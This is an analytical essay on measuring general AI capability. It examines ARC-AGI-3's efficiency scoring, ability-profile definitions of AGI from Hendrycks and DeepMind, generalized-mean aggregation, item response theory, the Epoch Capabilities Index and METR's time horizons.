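The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it uses. Thinking, writing code and using other tools do not count as actions.

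For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline, h, to the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline therefore excludes people who tried the level but didn't finish it. On the last level of sp80, the baseline comes from only two players.

If a system completes the level in a actions, its efficiency is h/a. Someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline has an efficiency of 0.5, which ARC Prize thinks is too much credit for such a slow solution. It therefore squares the ratio, so the system gets 0.25. It also limits the score to 1.15, because an accidental shortcut on one level could otherwise outweigh the rest of the game:

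S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.15², or about 1.32. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's official scoring rules also cap each level's score at 1.15.

The difference can change a game's score. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and a system uses 8 actions on each of the first four. It can still score 100% for the game if it takes up to 11 actions on the last level under the official rule, or up to 16 under the printed formula.

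Later levels count for more, because they are harder and depend less on luck. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the system completes the first k, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first part of the minimum prevents high efficiency from making up for levels a system never completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

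For example, suppose a system completes the first four levels of a five-level game, each with a baseline of 10 actions:

| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | unsolved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.5 and the weights to 15, so the system scores 2.5/15, or about 17%. This is below the limit for completing four levels, which is 10/15, or about 67%, so the limit doesn't change the score.

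ARC Prize changed the scoring rules on 14 April 2026, soon after the launch. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player and the maximum score for a level was 1.0, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize had found that an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible on at least one level, and that a weak score on one level kept otherwise excellent players below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

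### From under 1% to over 80%

The launch scores in *ARC-AGI-3* were all 0.5% or less. Scores had barely moved by May, when *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reported results for two newer models. They began to rise with GPT-5.6 Sol (The Algorithmic Bridge, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*), and most of the rise came with GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The December scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

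| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Small offline systems improved quickly too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard from an open model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card. The agent tests hypotheses about a game with short runs of actions, then saves the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any reusable code.

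The contest offers a $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Systems must be open source and run without internet access, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't qualify. Faisal reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% and that nobody won the grand prize. The grand prize carries over to the next contest under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the top score in 2026, the benchmark's last year in the contest. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won it. This and Faisal's article are press reports, not announcements by ARC Prize.

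### What rapid saturation says about the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Playing unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do seems to be good evidence of this ability. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

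This is partly because the score rises faster than the ability it measures. A system that completes every level with four times the baseline number of actions scores 6.25%. At twice the baseline it scores 25%, and at the baseline it scores 100%. Levels also come in a fixed order, so a system that overcomes one obstacle can reach later levels that are worth more.

The designers also look for tasks that people can do and current AI systems cannot. They describe this gap as a moving target that requires new versions of the test. A benchmark built from such tasks shows where current systems are weak, but a low score is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last.

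A more basic problem is that the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out priors (P), one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula. It measures the other term, experience, only roughly, by counting actions. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test based on Core Knowledge should not be used for systems with more extensive priors. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of games and puzzles, and there is evidence that some have trained on ARC-like tasks. Whatever part of this helps with the games belongs in P, and nobody knows how large that part is. The human players also had priors beyond Core Knowledge, since most adults know roughly how a video game works.

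Saturation therefore doesn't refute the definition, because a perfect score could come from a very efficient learner or from an ordinary one that already knew most of what it needed. But if unmeasured priors can always explain a success, no score of this kind can show that a system is intelligent in Chollet's sense. Under this definition, the benchmark needs controls, but one of them no longer works for the systems people most want to test.

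Chollet also predicted that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative and compared it to earlier hopes about chess. One result from the 2026 contest gives some reason to doubt the prediction. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is above the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of puzzles, and such a small model is unlikely to have broad abilities.

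### Whether to count actions or computation

ARC-AGI-3 penalises a system for extra actions in the game, but not for the computation it uses to choose them. After a few moves, a system could write its own simulation of the game, search millions of sequences of moves in it, and play the best one. GPT-6 Astra did something related when it turned the games into compact logical rules and used them to plan. A person who takes the same number of actions may have found the solution in a completely different way.

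GPT-6 Astra also cost far more per game than the human testers. It scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each. The testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is less than $21 a game. Differences between AI systems can be even larger. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

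One reason to count only actions is that they are often the scarce resource. A chemist can think about an experiment for a week, but each failed attempt uses up materials and may be dangerous. The rule also treats humans and AI systems alike, since neither is scored on thinking time. More thinking can also save money by reducing the number of moves. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000, almost twice as much as at its highest setting.

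Chollet deliberately left computation out of the formula and suggested that others could add it, along with time, energy and risk. Combining these into one score would require an exchange rate between actions and dollars, and there is no obvious one. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost and performance on separate axes, which seems better, but most people quote only the performance.

### What squaring changes

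Squaring the ratio can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A completes all five levels of a game but uses twice the baseline number of actions on each, while system B matches the baseline on the first three levels and never completes the fourth. Without squaring, A scores 50% and B scores 40%. Squaring lowers A's score to 25% and leaves B's at 40%.

Either ranking is defensible. Someone who wants a system that eventually completes the task would choose A, while someone who thinks intelligence is essentially efficient learning might choose B. Chollet's formula doesn't settle which ranking is right, because it divides by experience without squaring anything.

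However, the models' very low scores at the launch came mainly from failing the games, not from the squaring. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median on a level, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A system that scores 0.5% overall can therefore have completed levels worth at most about an eighth of the total weight.

### Whether generated worlds would be better

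ARC Prize's designers make each game by hand, which is slow and has produced only 110 private games. A program could generate new games indefinitely, so a leaked game would matter less and examiners could test with more games.

Two earlier benchmarks, CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, each tested systems on new levels of a single game whose level generator was public. Chollet objects that developers could work out how a generator operates, or use it to produce unlimited training data. A system could also do well on either benchmark and still be unable to play a different game.

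This objection is strong against a narrow generator but weaker against a very broad one, such as the random programs of the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. A developer learns very little from knowing how that generator works, and training on so many different worlds would hardly be a shortcut. Random worlds also make it easy to define what a score covers, but they may not test anything that people are good at or care about. This is one possible reason people did no better than a simple algorithm in the 2011 trial.

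Chollet's alternative is a task generator that keeps learning. It would produce tasks that are new and difficult for the system being tested but still solvable, and would draw on the real world so that it doesn't run out of variety. Scores would be harder to compare because each system would face different tasks.

As a simpler compromise, designers could invent new mechanics by hand and keep them private, while a program combines them into new games for each test. Each game would need its own human baseline, but at the rates ARC Prize paid, ten testers would cost about $200 a game, less than half the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on one.

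## Intelligence as a profile of human abilities

The ARC games test how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. People have many other abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation or following a tune. The third family of definitions lists human abilities and compares a machine with people on each one. The two main proposals, one led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and one from Google DeepMind, differ on which abilities to list and whether to add up the results.

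### From test scores to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a single hidden factor, g, for general intelligence. His work led to factor analysis, a method for inferring from the correlations between tests which factors could have produced them.

In the simplest version, two tests correlate only because both depend on g. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.48 with puzzles, while arithmetic and puzzles correlate at 0.42. The loading of vocabulary, λ (lambda), is then

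λ² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ = 0.8

A single general factor, g, rarely explains all the correlations between tests. If two memory tests have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on g, then g alone predicts a correlation of 0.30 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.55, the tests share something else, and the analyst adds a memory factor.

Psychologists argued for decades about how many of these extra factors there are. Louis Thurstone proposed seven abilities in 1938. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, which handles new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and his student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three layers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines their work, with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and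 dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the model, explicitly or implicitly.

The model describes how people differ from one another. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would produce no correlations, so factor analysis would miss it. A machine might lack that ability.

### The AGI score

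In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the CHC model, score each out of 10 points and add the scores. A total of 100 points (100%) counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain an economic term | 8 | 9 |
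| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
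| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten points for each ability are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 lost half the points for induction and the point for adaptation. Speed consists of ten one-point tests, and both models earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. One of the other seven tests, moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, is worth the same as planning.

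GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, meaning that it retained almost nothing from earlier sessions. Users work around this by putting whole documents or long histories into the model's context, the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. They also apply the term to web search when it makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

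The AGI score is a list of task descriptions with examples, which the authors call "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Existing datasets can help, but the authors usually treat a good result on one as necessary rather than sufficient. The definition can therefore outlast any particular test that leaks or saturates. But two graders can reach different totals. The authors accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. The score is not uncomputable in the mathematical sense, but no fixed procedure turns the descriptions into a number.

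It is also unclear what an ordinary person would score. A score of 100% is meant to represent someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus and would lose points for it. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a share of the available points, not of a typical adult's ability.

The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but the site has no later results to compare with that forecast.

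### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's first proposal, *Levels of AGI* (2023), treated performance and generality as separate dimensions but did not supply tests to measure them. It graded performance in steps, several defined by the percentage of skilled adults a system could match, and distinguished systems that reached a step in one narrow area from those that reached it across a wide range of areas.

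In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework for building such ability profiles. It draws on psychological experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of its ten faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

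Much of DeepMind's list of ten faculties differs from the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which spreads social skills across other abilities and has no separate entry for attention or metacognition. DeepMind leaves speed off its list because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but wants evaluators to measure it alongside every faculty.

The two groups also disagree about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues ask what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses, so a system that keeps good notes could do well on memory. But one of their examples supports Hendrycks and colleagues. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fair but doesn't settle which ability the test measures.

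DeepMind reports a percentile for each faculty, relative to the representative adult sample described earlier, and does not combine them into a total score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Most people would not meet even the first of these standards. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores do correlate, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in 11 would qualify.

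Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all adults get 98% or more on an easy memory test, a system with 97% ranks near the bottom. All systems that beat the best person in the sample get the same percentile, which supports Legg and Hutter's objection to relative scores. Burnell and colleagues recommend tasks of varied difficulty, which reduce the first problem, but the second remains for any faculty in which machines are far ahead of people.

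The paper illustrates its profiles with three hypothetical systems and does not profile a real one. Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

To help fill those five gaps, DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

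One winner in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its two creators, describes eight variants with 100 scenarios each. In half of the games, the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In the other half, the player must discover which creatures beat which in a series of battles. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, described this as a critical mistake, but kept building.

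The same account describes a way to test metacognition without asking a model how confident it is. The model can answer a question or abstain, with money at stake. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and abstaining costs nothing. To maximise its expected winnings, the model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8. If the model is neutral about risk, its confidence can be inferred from how its choices change as the stakes vary.

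Turn Bench does not yet meet the requirements of DeepMind's framework. Its human baseline is five people, all of whom found the games trivial, and anyone can play the games online. Its creator also sees no reason to assume that a good score carries over to real work.

There is less information about the grand prizes. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a site about software tools, reports that one went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed another winning entry as AI-generated. If they were right, that would cast more doubt on the judging than on the benchmark, since an AI-written test can be a good one. So far the competition has supplied candidate tests for five faculties, which is much less than a measured profile across ten.

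### The generalized mean

Anyone who wants a single number from a profile has to choose how to combine its parts. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten abilities because a model can then offset a complete failure in one with excellence in another. The alternative uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ it is

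M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. When p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10:

| Rule | Exponent | Result |
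|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 18 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10 |

The rule for combining scores matters much less when the scores are close together. For 50 and 60, the arithmetic mean is 55 and the harmonic mean is 54.5. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so designers of human tests could add up scores without much controversy, but language models have far more uneven profiles.

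Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh, and therefore averages over all exponents between them:

AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp

AUC stands for "area under the curve". On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

### How a single zero affects GPT-5's score

GPT-5's ten scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 57%. The zero for memory storage makes the geometric mean zero, along with the generalized mean for every negative exponent. The generalized mean is above zero for positive exponents, for example 49% at p = 0.5 and 20% at p = 0.1. Its average over exponents from −1 to 1 is about 22%.

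Fourati replaces exact zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁶, described as the smallest competence a test could detect. The paper's figures for GPT-5 are inconsistent. On the paper's scale of 0 to 100, this floor would give a geometric mean of about 10%. The printed value is 16%, which fits a scale of 0 to 1, and the text describes the result as near zero. The main text also uses a total of 58%, although the appendix scores average 57%.

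These slips hardly affect the AUC, but a more realistic floor would. No test of memory can tell a competence of 0.0001% from one of 1%. The next table changes only GPT-5's score for memory storage:

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% (a floor of 10⁻⁶ on the 0–1 scale) | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 48% |

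The last row shows what would happen if a grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for storage. The ordinary average would rise by one percentage point, and Fourati's measure would double. Fourati presents a similar calculation, with storage raised to 30%, as evidence that the measure rewards progress on a system's worst weakness. The measure does reward such progress, but it also depends mostly on the score that is hardest to measure accurately, which in this case a person assigns by hand.

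The outcome also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. DeepMind's list has one memory faculty for both storage and retrieval. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged their two memory abilities in the same way, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for memory, and the geometric mean of its nine scores would have been 54% instead of zero. Dividing abilities further lowers the score. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, and the geometric mean of the parts of reasoning, with the same weights and floor, is 19%. Fourati concludes that even 24% overstates GPT-5's general competence. But a rule this sensitive to grouping needs a justification for the grouping it uses, and the CHC model, which is based on differences between people, does not obviously provide one for machines.

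Fourati also applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where the ranking of two models depends on which mean is used. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8% against 16.8%). The largest cause is a set of contest mathematics problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. This gap of 0.6 points affects the harmonic mean more than a gap of almost 33 points on a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

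As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its 24% total than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it. On the benchmarks Fourati lists, GPT-5.1 scores from 1% to 94%, so almost any total would be close to its score on one of them.

### Whether strengths should offset weaknesses

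Fourati mainly argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage, so a complete failure in one ability limits the rest, much as an engine's worst part limits the whole engine. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but add up the ability scores.

The right rule depends on the tasks. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at steps that need reasoning and 50% of the time at steps that need memory. If half of its tasks need only reasoning and the other half only memory, it succeeds on 70% of them, which is the arithmetic mean. If every task needs both, and the failures are independent, it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which is the square of the geometric mean. Long projects are more like the second case, where the argument for penalising gaps is strongest.

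Some weaknesses matter less because a system can work around them. A blind person would get a very low score for visual processing, and the geometric mean would put that person far below sighted people with otherwise identical abilities. Few would accept this as a measure of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The same leniency might apply to a model that makes up for poor storage with well-organised notes, if the notes work over weeks of use, which evaluators can test directly.

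Fourati also appeals to the correlations between human abilities, but these do not show that one ability can't compensate for another. Human intelligence tests rely on the same correlations and still add up the scores from their parts.

### Weights, totals and profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and describe this as one of many reasonable schemes. An advantage of equal weights is that they are hard to adjust in favour of a particular system. The objection is that moving a pointer and making a plan are not equally important, and that an employer or a regulator would have good reasons to weight them differently. Fourati, too, thinks planning and adaptation count for too little.

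The weights affect GPT-5's score less than the averaging rule does. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the score would fall from 57% to 51%. If memory storage counted for 5%, the score would rise to 60%. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it can't rank lower under any of these rules, whatever the weights.

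The choice of rule also doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. No ability can score above 100%, so every generalized mean reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. The dispute is about how to describe systems that score below 100%.

For that purpose, a total is easy to follow over time, and whoever computes it has to state how much each ability counts. But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Readers can apply their own weights to a profile, and it seems the better choice for anyone deciding what to use a system for.

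Even a profile requires combining some results, because measuring each faculty takes many tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either simply aggregating the results or using item response theory, which estimates ability from the pattern of successes and failures on tasks of different difficulty.

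## Putting different tasks on one scale

A score of 70% can represent different levels of ability on two benchmarks, because one may have much harder tasks. Averaging scores across benchmarks does not correct for this, and it makes the ranking of systems depend on how many easy benchmarks are included. Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while system B scores 80% and 35%. B has the higher average, 57.5% to 55%. If an evaluator adds a second easy benchmark and both systems repeat their scores from the first, A leads by 66.7% to 65%.

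### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Its two-parameter formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that a test-taker solves an item, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The slope a describes how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one who is two units above it succeeds 88% of the time.

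The formula can also be written as ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b). The left-hand side, called the log-odds, turns a success rate into a distance between ability and difficulty.

This makes it possible to compare systems that took none of the same items. In an invented example, system A took only item set X, system B took only set Y, and system C took both. All items within a set are equally difficult, and every item has a slope of 1.

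| System | Score on set X | Score on set Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 50% |
| C | 73% | 27% |

C's scores have log-odds of about 1 and −1, so C is one unit above the difficulty of X and one unit below that of Y. Y is therefore two units harder than X. A is two units above X, which puts it level with Y. B is also level with Y, so A and B are equally able, although their scores differ by 38 percentage points.

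The link through C adds uncertainty. With 100 items in each set, the difference between A and B has a standard error of about half a unit, so either could be almost a full unit ahead. The result also depends on the slopes. If the slope for Y is 2 instead of 1, C is only half a unit below Y's difficulty, and B falls half a unit behind A. Evaluators cannot estimate the slopes from a single linking system, so they need many systems that took both sets.

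Item response theory in this form assumes that one ability determines a test-taker's chance of success, and that an item is equally difficult for everyone. Contamination violates the second assumption, because an item is unusually easy for a system that has already seen the answer. The formula also assumes that once a test-taker's ability is known, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Ten questions about the same passage usually violate this assumption, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

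A test gives the most information about systems that solve around half of it. With 100 items and a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2 units at a score of 50% and 1 unit at 99%. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely, and a score of zero causes the same problem in the other direction. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare, but that assumption then largely determines the result. Guessing raises the floor on multiple-choice tests, to 25% with four options, and some versions of the formula add a third parameter for this.

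### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were a single item, because results on individual questions are often unavailable:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would contain 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

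Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero is. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that the published index uses a different zero and unit, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

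The index summarises the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² between fitted and actual scores is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with one built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

However, a single number hides specialisation. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Treating a benchmark as one item also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models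 had done well on them. Some of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

The index has recently become important in the debate about whether AI progress is accelerating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

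Ho and colleagues had already found a similar change around April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated data sets that had none. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, but cautions that these metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

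### METR's time horizon

Readers can't tell from a capability of 2.65 what GPT-5 can do. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in this unit, at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the system spends on it. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

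METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Each AI system then attempts the task about six times, and METR fits the curve

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time, and α and β (beta) describe the system. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the system succeeds about 23% of the time. Its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes.

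Horizons have grown from minutes to more than a day of work:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks several times over this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

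The time horizon and the Epoch index largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) converts a model's capability, C, into a horizon in minutes, with an R² of 0.85. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the time a task takes people is a good proxy for its difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with time. Longer tasks were generally harder, but those that took people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen families of tasks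 better than a straight line did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general software ability better than it measures the length of task a system can complete.

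Repeated attempts by one system at one task add less evidence than they seem to. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. METR similarly reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account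 raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

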